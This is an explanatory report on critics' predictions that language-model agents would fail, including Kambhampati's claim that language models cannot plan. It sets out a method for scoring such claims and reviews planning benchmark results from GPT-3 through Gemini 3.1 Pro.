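# Critics' predictions that language-model agents would fail, and how they have held up

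## What language-model agents are, and what critics said they could not do

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. People use agents to write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and handle customer requests. Agents first attracted wide attention in 2023, and the large AI companies made them central to their plans for 2025. From 2022 on, several prominent researchers and commentators said that the approach would fail, or at least take far longer to work than the companies promised. Some said that a language model cannot plan. Others said that its small errors must accumulate, that it loses track of what it is doing in long tasks, that it cannot operate an ordinary computer, or that it fails too often for real work.

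### From language model to agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the model has no separate store in which an idea or a strategy persists from one token to the next, so for each new token it has to recover everything from the text so far.

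The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), put the amount at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Since 2024 the leading companies have added reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final results and so teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. It still produces one token at a time, but it writes many more of them before it answers.

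On its own, a language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold (or harness), the surrounding software that provides prompts, tools, memory, checks and retries. The scaffold gives the model a list of commands it may use, such as "search the web" or "run this program". When the model writes one of these commands, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or money. An agent is the model and scaffold together, so the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

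Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. The usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. One old benchmark, from automated planning research, is Blocks World, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A program can check whether any proposed sequence works, which is much harder to do for a request like "organise my trip".

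### One small task

Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest flight from New York to Paris that leaves on a certain Friday and lands before noon on Saturday, and to fill in the booking form without paying.

The agent first needs a plan. It has to know to compare fares before booking, and to include the price of a suitcase if the traveller has one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher and one of the critics, wrote about planning in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. He distinguishes general knowledge about how such jobs are done from the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that work together. In this case, the steps must ensure that the cheap connection through London does not land at one airport and leave from another. He argues that people see a language model produce general planning knowledge and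 mistakenly conclude that it has assembled a workable plan.

The agent must then execute the task, which may take thirty or fifty steps, such as searching the right date, reading the price in the right currency and opening the right fare. If it enters the wrong Friday at step three and doesn't notice and go back to fix it, the result is useless even if every later step is correct.

Memory matters more as the job goes on. By the fourth airline's site, the text contains many pages of search results, and the condition about landing before noon is far above them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a scaffold may shorten or summarise the older parts, and the condition may be lost. In an October 2025 interview (Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), Karpathy, another of the critics, compared text in the context window to a person's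 working memory, and what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The working memory is lost when the job ends, so the next time this traveller wants a flight, the agent will have the detail about the suitcase only if the scaffold saved a note.

Finally, the agent has to fill in the form. Some companies offer an interface through which programs can exchange data directly, but most booking pages are designed for a person using a mouse. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how the company's model Claude handles such pages by moving a cursor, clicking on the relevant place and typing on a virtual keyboard. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, explained that the user supplies the computer, and the user's software sends the model text together with screenshots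 of the computer's current state. This is an indirect way to pick an item from a menu, and it can fail. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, cites a case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

### The systems, 2023 to 2026

Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, set the pattern for language-model agents. The user typed in a goal, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the next step as a command, and the software ran the command and repeated the cycle. BabyAGI, which appeared around the same time, kept a list of tasks that the model rewrote as it worked. OpenAI had made GPT-4 for text and conversation, so in these first agents the scaffold (the software around the model) had to supply nearly every other ability.

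In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A month later Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public test.

OpenAI launched Operator, which used a web browser, in January 2025, and ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as working on its own virtual computer, switching between a text browser, a visual browser and a command line while keeping the context of the task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces this description in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (August 2025). Coding agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, came into daily use among programmers the same year. Newport, who is otherwise scathing about 2025, grants that these agents had become impressively good at multi-step programming jobs, but argues that nothing equivalent arrived for other kinds of work.

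By late 2026 new models were arriving almost monthly. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists Anthropic's releases since May: Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, then Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September. Anthropic had also merged Cowork, its agent for office work, with its ordinary chat product, which made the distinction between a chatbot and an agent less clear to its customers too. So critics who wrote about "language models" in 2023 were describing systems with quite different training and scaffolds from today's.

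### The critics

Kambhampati teaches at Arizona State University, works on automated planning and once headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. He began testing language models on planning problems in the summer of 2022. He would still use large language models (LLMs), in an arrangement he calls "LLM-Modulo". The model proposes plans, and a separate program or a human expert with reliable knowledge of the problem checks them and reports any faults back to the model.

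LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI. AMI builds what LeCun calls world models. A world model predicts the state of the world that would follow from an imagined series of actions, and a planner then searches for the series that ends nearest to the goal. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun illustrates this with a trip to Paris, planned on several levels at once, from reaching the airport down to leaving his New York University office and finding a taxi. His view of language models has shifted somewhat. In 2024 his slides listed mathematics, planning and the use of tools among the things they are not good for. In October 2026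 he told an audience in Seoul that they excel at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is not like that, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He has long argued that making models bigger will not by itself produce general intelligence, and in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) he declared that the attempt to get there by scaling had failed. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI research, and he considers world models a central part of it. In a post from early 2025, he expected agents to be worth trillions eventually and doubted only that reliable ones would arrive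 this decade outside narrow uses, though people sometimes take him to say that agents will never come.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), propose better measurement rather than a different kind of machine. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with colleagues, borrows from fields such as nuclear safety, where engineers care whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change and whether anyone can predict when it will fail. The paper argues that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable, so researchers must test reliability separately.

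Unlike the other critics, Karpathy has spent much of his career building the things he criticises. He was a founding member of OpenAI and then ran AI at Tesla. In May 2026, he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training Claude's successors, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). When he told Patel seven months earlier that agents "just don't work", he also said that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. He objected to the slogan that 2025 would be the year of agents. He expected a decade of work on problems he considered difficult but tractable.

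These critics disagree about whether and how to use language models. LeCun, speaking at New York University in September 2025, told anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all, according to the trade site PPC Land. Karpathy thinks agents need a language model first. In OpenAI's early years, he tried to build an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he now thinks the project was hopeless because there was no language model to build it on. Kambhampati would keep the language model but not rely on it to judge whether a plan is correct.

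The critics also mean different things by "agent". Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern who learns on the job. Willison replied that nobody would get that in 2025, but that coding agents that run tools in a loop already existed and were very good. Both can be right, because Willison's coding tools are agents by the definition at the head of this section, and Karpathy's intern is an agent that meets a much higher standard.

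Doubts also came from inside the industry. Goldman (2025), in *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*, reported from a summit in Berkeley where a head of engineering at OpenAI said that agents had not yet lived up to their promise and had hardly changed his working day. A reviewer for the newsletter Understanding AI tried three computer-using agents and found none of them close to ready. The reviewer assumed the faults would be fixed, but doubted whether anyone would want such a product even then.

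### The five claims

The table below gives one clear version of each claim, though each has had many. The claim about coherence can't be attributed to one person, and the wording here is Goldman's summary of the mood in Berkeley. Karpathy's remark that one cannot tell an agent something and have it remember is similar, but he was speaking of memory that lasts from one job to the next. LeCun repeated his claim about errors in September 2025, and by then his slide also stated the assumption that the errors are independent of one another, which the 2024 version had left out.

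| Claim | Who made it | When | In what words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot plan | Kambhampati, in Communications of the ACM | 2023 | No "compelling reason to believe that LLMs do reasoning/planning as it is normally understood" |
| Small errors must accumulate into failure | LeCun, lecture at Harvard | 28 March 2024 | "This diverges exponentially. It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." |
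| Agents lose coherence over long tasks | Speakers at the Berkeley summit, as summarised by Goldman | August 2025 | "They may not remember what came before." |
| Agents cannot operate computers | Karpathy, interviewed by Patel | October 2025 | "they can't do computer use and all this stuff" |
| Agents are too unreliable for real work | Marcus, in his predictions for 2025 | 1 January 2025 | "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" |

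## How to judge a claim that an agent cannot do something

Most of the sentences in the table above are too vague to score. LeCun's "not fixable (without a major redesign)" depends on what counts as a redesign, and Marcus's "far from reliable" depends on how reliable an agent has to be. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of expert predictions, said that prominent pundits offer vivid scenarios without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Good Judgment, a forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, asked people at a workshop what probability they would put on "a fair chance" of success, the words an adviser used before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. Tetlock and Scoblic argue in *The Power of Precise Predictions*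 that vagueness also leads to overconfidence, because a prediction that nothing can disprove doesn't put anyone's reputation at risk.

"Can't" can mean that a system failed a recent test, or that nothing of its kind will ever succeed. So before looking at any evidence, a scorer has to settle six things: which systems the claim covers, which task, what standard of success, by what date, how strong the claim is, and what mechanism its author proposes. The example here is "LLMs can't plan", from the title of a 2024 position paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, which continues "but can help planning in LLM-Modulo frameworks".

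### Six things to fix

A claim might cover a bare model, a model with tools and a scaffold, or any language model that anyone will ever build. Kambhampati and colleagues write that language models cannot plan "by themselves", and they expect good results from a model with an outside checker. Their test results come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. In a footnote, they narrow the claim further, saying that asking a model to reason step by step, or training it on step-by-step data, changes the question. Many authors are less careful. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than the particular models tested.

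The task needs to be defined with the same care. By "plan", Kambhampati and colleagues mean a sequence of actions that a machine could carry out and that ends at the goal, with no step undoing what another step needs. A wedding plan, by contrast, is an outline that nobody will follow exactly. Even the stricter definition leaves open whether any valid plan will do or only the shortest.

Whether an agent can do something depends on whether it has to succeed once, usually or every time. In one set of tests, on average about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal, so GPT-4 could plan if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed usually. It also matters whether people meet the same standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias in which machines are scored against an inflated picture of what people can do.

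A claim in the present tense applies only to the systems of its time, unless its author says otherwise. Kambhampati and colleagues treated their claim this way, rerunning their tests on newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose results might have overturned it.

Claims differ in strength as well as date. An author can claim that systems do not do something, that they will not do it before some year, or that they cannot do it in principle. The same paper makes the first and third kinds of claim. It reports test scores and also argues that a system taking constant time over each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

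Finally, a reader can check the mechanism proposed to explain the failure. Kambhampati and colleagues think that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they recall and adapt plans from their training text rather than work out new ones. Their evidence is the obfuscated task, a planning problem whose meaningful names are replaced by unrelated words or random strings while its logic stays the same. The change doesn't affect conventional planning programs, but it reduced the scores of the language models of early 2024 almost to zero.

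### Four verdicts on one sentence

Once the six things are fixed, a claim can receive one of four verdicts. It is *refuted* if evidence shows it is false as worded. It *held to its date* if it was true of the systems or period it covered but is no longer true. It *still holds* if the best systems of late 2026 have the limitation. It is *unscoreable* if it is so vague, or so easy to reinterpret, that no result could count against it. A clear claim that nobody has tested properly gets no verdict until somebody does, because calling it unscoreable would blame the author for a gap in the research.

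The most useful evidence on planning for judging such claims is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, gave the models no tools, and checked every answer with a program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the best conventional planner, with thirty minutes for each problem, solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every name in the problems was replaced with a random string.

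| Reading of "LLMs can't plan" | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The models of early 2024, by themselves, usually fail on obfuscated Blocks World problems | The best result was 26 correct plans out of 600 | Held to its date |
| No language model will ever solve hard planning problems by itself | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 without tools | Refuted |
| A language model cannot guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find a plan where one exists | Conventional planners can carry such guarantees; a language model's output has none | Still holds |
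| A language model that answers at once, with no written reasoning, cannot plan | Neither set of tests covers the best current models with reasoning switched off | None yet |
| Whatever plans they produce, language models don't really plan | No result could count against it | Unscoreable |

A small change in wording can make a claim false. Without the word "obfuscated", the claim in the first row would have been false for at least one model when the paper appeared, because Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of ordinary Blocks World problems when given the instructions without an example.

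### What successes and failures are evidence of

One sound success refutes a claim that something can never happen. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 steps for Corrêa and colleagues. Luck can't explain that many correct steps, so this plan alone refutes the claim that a language model cannot carry a long plan through to the end. It is hardly any evidence of how often GPT-5 would produce another. When an agent could succeed by luck, the number of attempts matters a great deal. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries, and one success is enough to make a promotional video. A demonstration is sound if the task is new, somebody other than the agent checks the result, nobody steers the agent along the way, and the demonstrator reports the number of attempts.

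Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a creature has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. For example, babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Yet in psychologists' puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, because they expect the unsupported object to fall. They drop their toys because they lack control of their hands.

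The equivalent in AI is under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out an ability it has. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models scored lower when the test method made extra demands on them, especially small models. For example, a model can fail a grammar test when asked which of two sentences is better, but pass when the tester compares the probabilities it gives them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a model can solve a problem it previously failed just because the tester lets it write a longer chain of reasoning.

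Recent papers can still rely on tests of older models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) opens with the statement that large language models "perform poorly on classical planning". The plans it tested came from Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, with output capped at 2,048 tokens. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 65,536 tokens for its reasoning alone. The study is a clean experiment on Qwen, whose success rate fell from 67.5% to 40% when only the names in the same 40 Blocks World problems were changed. The cap may not have caused any of the failures, but the study can't support a claim about language models in October 2026.

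Readers often can't tell whether under-elicitation has happened. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full give the date of the tests. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on or off. But they also caution that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". An old failure may well recur in a new model, and someone has to rerun the test to find out whether it does.

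Sometimes the fault lies in the task. Epoch AI, a research group, went through OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer-use tasks, and judged that about 10% have errors serious enough to make them invalid. One asks for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the program that marks the answer insists on noon for both days, which the instruction never mentions. Medical examinations have the same trouble. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark's answer keys. It looked at 94 questions that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight of them agreed on the same "wrong" answer, or at any rate on one outside the key. The audit found fault with the key in 59. (The auditor was itself a language model, so this is a reason to recheck those questions more than a final count.)

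*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated organisation, has a good rule for deciding when a failure counts. The agent must have been able to know what was expected, and the task must have been possible. The check must fail the behaviour it is meant to catch and pass the behaviour it is meant to allow. The situation being tested must have come up during the run, and the record must be good enough to determine what happened.

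When a test meets these conditions and the obvious obstacles are gone, repeated failure points to inability. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people. They taught him sign language because a chimpanzee's throat is poorly suited to speaking English. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much harder to attribute a chimpanzee's failure to learn language to its throat.

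Passed tests can also mislead, for example through contamination, where a model has seen the test problems, or close variants of them, in training. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems to avoid this, but Gemini's reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains when their names were replaced with random ones. For example, it identified a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle Sokoban. In the four domains it did not recognise, the random names reduced the number of problems it solved only from 141 to 134, so familiarity explains little of the result there.

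A test can also measure less than its name suggests. About 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only commands typed in a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that agents can use a mouse and a screen. Lax marking also inflates scores. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit", and the marking program accepts a zoom level too small for anyone to read the spreadsheet. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that weak checks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, accept incorrect fixes. Some systems also get the right answer from the wrong clue. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the rulers doctors tend to place beside malignant growths.

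Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that a score is evidence from which someone infers an ability. That inference requires a definition of ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical one that suits agents well: a system is capable of something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An under-elicited agent may fail because it has not "tried" in this sense, and working out whether an agent succeeds reliably takes some arithmetic.

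### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose that an agent fails on each run with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs a clean series so long that an agent failing 1% of the time would produce it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

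So the tester needs 299 clean runs. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which presents a method for stopping hopeless agent runs early, gives the same figure for certifying that the method keeps 99% of the runs that would have succeeded, and 149 for 98%. In general, n clean runs show that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs to establish the 1% bound.

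A critic has a much easier job. If an agent's true failure rate were 1%, three or more failures in twenty runs would happen about once in a thousand such trials, so a critic who sees three can reject the 1% figure. The critic loses this advantage when claiming that an agent almost never succeeds, because the same formula then applies to the critic's own claim. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) took seven eligibility questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered wrongly in March 2026, all with rules of the form "A unless B, unless C", and asked it each one ten times. All 70 answers were wrong, which limits its success rate on those questions to about 4.2%. By April most of the failures had gone, although the model's name was the same. A claim in March that the model could not answer those questions would have been accurate when made but largely out of date within weeks.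 Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative, and they present this instability as a reason to buy one.

The 300-run rule depends on two assumptions that testers often break. One is that the test tasks resemble the real work. Three hundred clean runs on short booking forms are no guide to how an agent will handle tax returns. The other is that the tester decides in advance how many runs to do. A tester who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row, even from an agent that fails more than 1% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that holds no matter when the tester stops. It is a bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, which is often what a developer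 most wants to know before a release.

Reliability is hard to test on long jobs. If a job takes a skilled person a day, 299 runs amount to more than a year of human work, and somebody has to check it all. No amount of testing can show that an agent never fails, so critics who call agents unreliable and companies that call them reliable should both name a task and a failure rate. How often an agent succeeds on every repeat of the same task has to be measured separately.

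### Moving the goalposts

Critics move the goalposts when they redefine the task after an agent has done it, often by objecting to how the agent did it. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism: the critic grants that the machine performs as well as people, but concludes that it lacks the real ability because it works differently. They think the fair question is whether the machine's method is general. By that test, a machine that can add any numbers by an unfamiliar procedure is competent at addition, unlike one that looks up sums in a giant memorised table. If a critic first claimed that models cannot produce valid plans, the objection that they do not produce them as people do is a new claim.

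A critic is not moving the goalposts by relying on a limit that was part of the original claim. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote their footnote about step-by-step reasoning before OpenAI released o1, so it counts as such a limit. However, the footnote applies only to their argument from constant time per token. The same paper also reports that asking models to reason step by step had done little to improve their plans, and later results can overturn that finding. Similarly, a critic who said that agents can't operate a screen and mouse can fairly set aside the OSWorld tasks that need neither.

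Defenders of agents make their own version of this mistake when they read a claim about present systems as a claim about all future ones. Gemini solved 245 problems, but that is not evidence that Kambhampati was wrong about GPT-4. In the same tests, GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20, or none when the names were random. People who take Marcus to say that agents will never come make the same mistake. Defenders also say "agents can do this" when they mean that the next model will.

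When either side revises a claim, the original keeps its verdict and the revision counts as a new claim with its own date. LeCun was free to change his mind about language models and mathematics, but his 2024 slide is still scored as it stood in 2024.

### Scoring the mechanism separately

A critic can correctly explain why something is hard for agents and still wrongly predict that it won't happen. One example is the argument that language models are limited because they spend constant time on each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer in a single pass. The same work found that each further token the model writes extends what it can compute, so writing out its reasoning is a way around the limit. In early 2024, someone who fully understood this mechanism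 could still have made a bad forecast by not expecting companies to train models to write thousands of tokens before answering.

A forecast that models will fail can also be correct when the reason given for it is wrong. Millière and Rathkopf recount a possible example, a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models did badly without a tool. If Webb and colleagues are right, poor counting explains the result.

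The claim that language models plan by approximate retrieval has held up only in part. A model that could only recall plans should collapse when the names change, and in early 2024 the models did. With the names changed, however, GPT-5 solved only about a quarter fewer problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. These drops are too small for retrieval by familiar words to be the main explanation, but every language model that solved any problems with the familiar words solved fewer without them, so the idea had some merit. Counts of solved problems can't fully settle the question. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that such counts prove that language models can plan, but objects that they obscure how the models reason and at what point the quality of their plans breaks down.

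### Safeguards

Ideally, the claimant and the scorer agree before the test on the most defensible wording of the claim that could still turn out to be false. It is too late to do that for claims from 2023, so the next best option is the claimant's own test from the time, which the scorer can't have invented to suit the outcome. Kambhampati's group, for example, used problems with definite right and wrong answers, a program to check the plans, and obfuscated names.

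Researchers should set their criteria before they have a result. Debnath and colleagues, whose first sentence this report criticized above as too sweeping, did this well. Their paper is mainly about a program they built to estimate how hard a planning problem is. They declared beforehand that it would count as useful only if it beat the best existing method in every comparison, by more than the variation between training runs. It lost badly to a much older technique, and they published that as their main finding. Their program performed best in another experiment, on deciding which problems to hand to a language model, and without the written criterion they could easily have emphasized that result instead.

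Whoever judges the claim should not know who made it. The audit in *From Small to Large* kept its auditor blind by mixing disputed questions with ordinary ones and showing only the question, the options and the official answer, not what any model had said. A second reviewer was then instructed to defend the official answer, and 125 of 136 objections survived. For a claim about agents, the organiser would remove the names of the critic, the company and the model. This works less well for famous claims, since most people in the field would recognise "LLMs can't plan" even without a name.

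Some cases will stay ambiguous, so the scorer needs rules for them in advance. *CoworkerBench* voids any run in which the planned events did not occur, and leaves a run unscored if the judge leaves even one check undecided. Similar rules can apply to claims. If a sentence has two fair readings, the scorer reports a verdict on each, side by side. If the judges can't agree on what a piece of evidence shows, it counts for neither party, and the scorer lists it so that readers can see how much evidence was excluded.

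### Objections

Anyone who blames an agent's failure on under-elicitation should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the score rises. Otherwise, a sceptic may object that an enthusiast can always say a better prompt would have worked. Until someone shows this improvement, the failure is evidence that the system does not do the task, though it is weaker evidence that it can't. Some claims are about ordinary use. A claim that agents are no good to an office worker should be tested with the settings an office worker would have, because an ability that only a specialist can bring out doesn't help that worker much.

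Enthusiasts might make the opposite complaint, that charity lets a critic retreat to a narrow claim that was true while the public remembers the broad one that was false. This has some merit, since far more people saw the words "LLMs can't plan" than read a footnote about the nature of the prompt. The title should therefore be scored as well as the text. A broad claim in a title still counts as a claim if the text later qualifies it, so a paper can be marked "refuted" for its title and "held to its date" for its experiments.

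Hindsight is a more serious problem, and the safeguards only reduce it. Anyone scoring a 2023 claim in late 2026 already knows the outcome when choosing how to read the claim and which tests to apply. Using the claimant's own tests narrows the choice, but a biased scorer can still decide which of them to put first. Publishing all the readings, as in the table above, lets readers see where they would have chosen differently.

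Using only four verdicts is also crude, because a forecast that missed by a month gets the same verdict as one that missed by a decade. A numerical score can show the size of the miss when a critic gave a date, but most critics did not give one.

The last objection is that sentences like "LLMs can't plan" were warnings more than forecasts. Kambhampati wanted people to stop trusting a model's plan without checking it, and someone who followed that advice in 2024 was better off, even if the claim itself has since failed. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to score the advice separately from the claim. Corrêa and colleagues, whose results are the strongest evidence against the claim, followed the advice themselves by running every plan through a separate checking program and throwing out the ones that failed.

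## The claim that language models cannot plan

The claim that LLMs can't plan rests on an account of how language models answer questions, which *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls "universal approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of the many texts it was trained on, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. On this view, the mixing explains why a model can write a new poem and why it may garble an existing one.

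Planning requires search. A planner has to try a sequence of actions, back up when it reaches a dead end, and try another. Kambhampati sees nothing in the training or use of language models to suggest that they do this. When a model does produce a correct plan, he suspects that its training data contained something very similar. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

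Kambhampati also responded to remedies that other researchers had proposed. He allowed that further training on solved planning problems (fine-tuning) might improve a model's guesses, but only by turning planning into a memory task. If a person keeps prompting the model until the plan comes out right, the person is doing the planning, much as the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, unknowingly gave it the answers. He also saw no reason to expect a model to catch its own mistakes. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but that helps only a system that works its answers out, because a model that retrieves its plans would also retrieve its assessment of them.

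The reply about fine-tuning could make the argument untestable, because if every gain from training counts as better memory, no score could show that a model plans. The obfuscated task still provides a test, since a model that only retrieves should fail once the names change.

### A problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and the goal, which is the set of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it is taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds after the last action. Researchers write these problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

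In Blocks World, a single hand moves blocks around a table. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, which is no longer on the table. The other actions are putting a block down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it.

Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one, with a red block beside them, and the goal is a tower with orange on red and red on blue. It is tempting to take the blue block off and put orange on red straight away, since that achieves half the goal. But then red is stuck under orange and can't go onto blue until orange comes off again. The shortest plan puts red on blue first:

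| Step | Ordinary names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack blue from orange | feast c from a |
| 2 | put down blue | succumb c |
| 3 | pick up red | attack b |
| 4 | stack red on blue | overcome b from c |
| 5 | pick up orange | attack a |
| 6 | stack orange on red | overcome a from b |

The right-hand column shows the same plan in what Kambhampati's group calls Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces "picking up" with "attack" and "the hand is empty" with "harmony". The prompt still gives every rule in full, so a patient reader could work out the plan without knowing that it is about blocks. Another version replaces the words with random strings. Drew McDermott introduced this kind of renaming into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on the names.

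A program called a validator marks the answer, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible. It starts from the initial facts, takes the actions in order, checks each one's preconditions and updates the facts. If the plan above left out step 2, the validator would reject it at step 3, because the hand would still be holding the blue block.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, a June 2022 paper by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved three of 500 Blocks World problems. Each prompt explained the rules in English, showed a solved example and posed a new problem.

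GPT-3 also did badly on some much easier questions. When the new problem was the example itself with its goals in a different order, GPT-3 only had to copy the plan, and it did so in 387 of 500 cases. When the goal was the same but spelled out in more detail, it succeeded in 110. When the answer was the opening steps of the plan it had seen, it got none right. Despite the paper's title, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models could never reason about actions.

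These tests grew into PlanBench, the benchmark the group has used ever since. Its main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of them when the prompt contained the rules but no example. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 solved theirs. In a second domain, Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved at most 28 of 200 problems.

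GPT-4's plans were often far from correct. When the researchers regraded its Blocks World plans as if the hand could make any move at any time and no move undid another, about 39% still failed to reach the goal. Even after fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems, the older GPT-3 solved only 122 of the 600.

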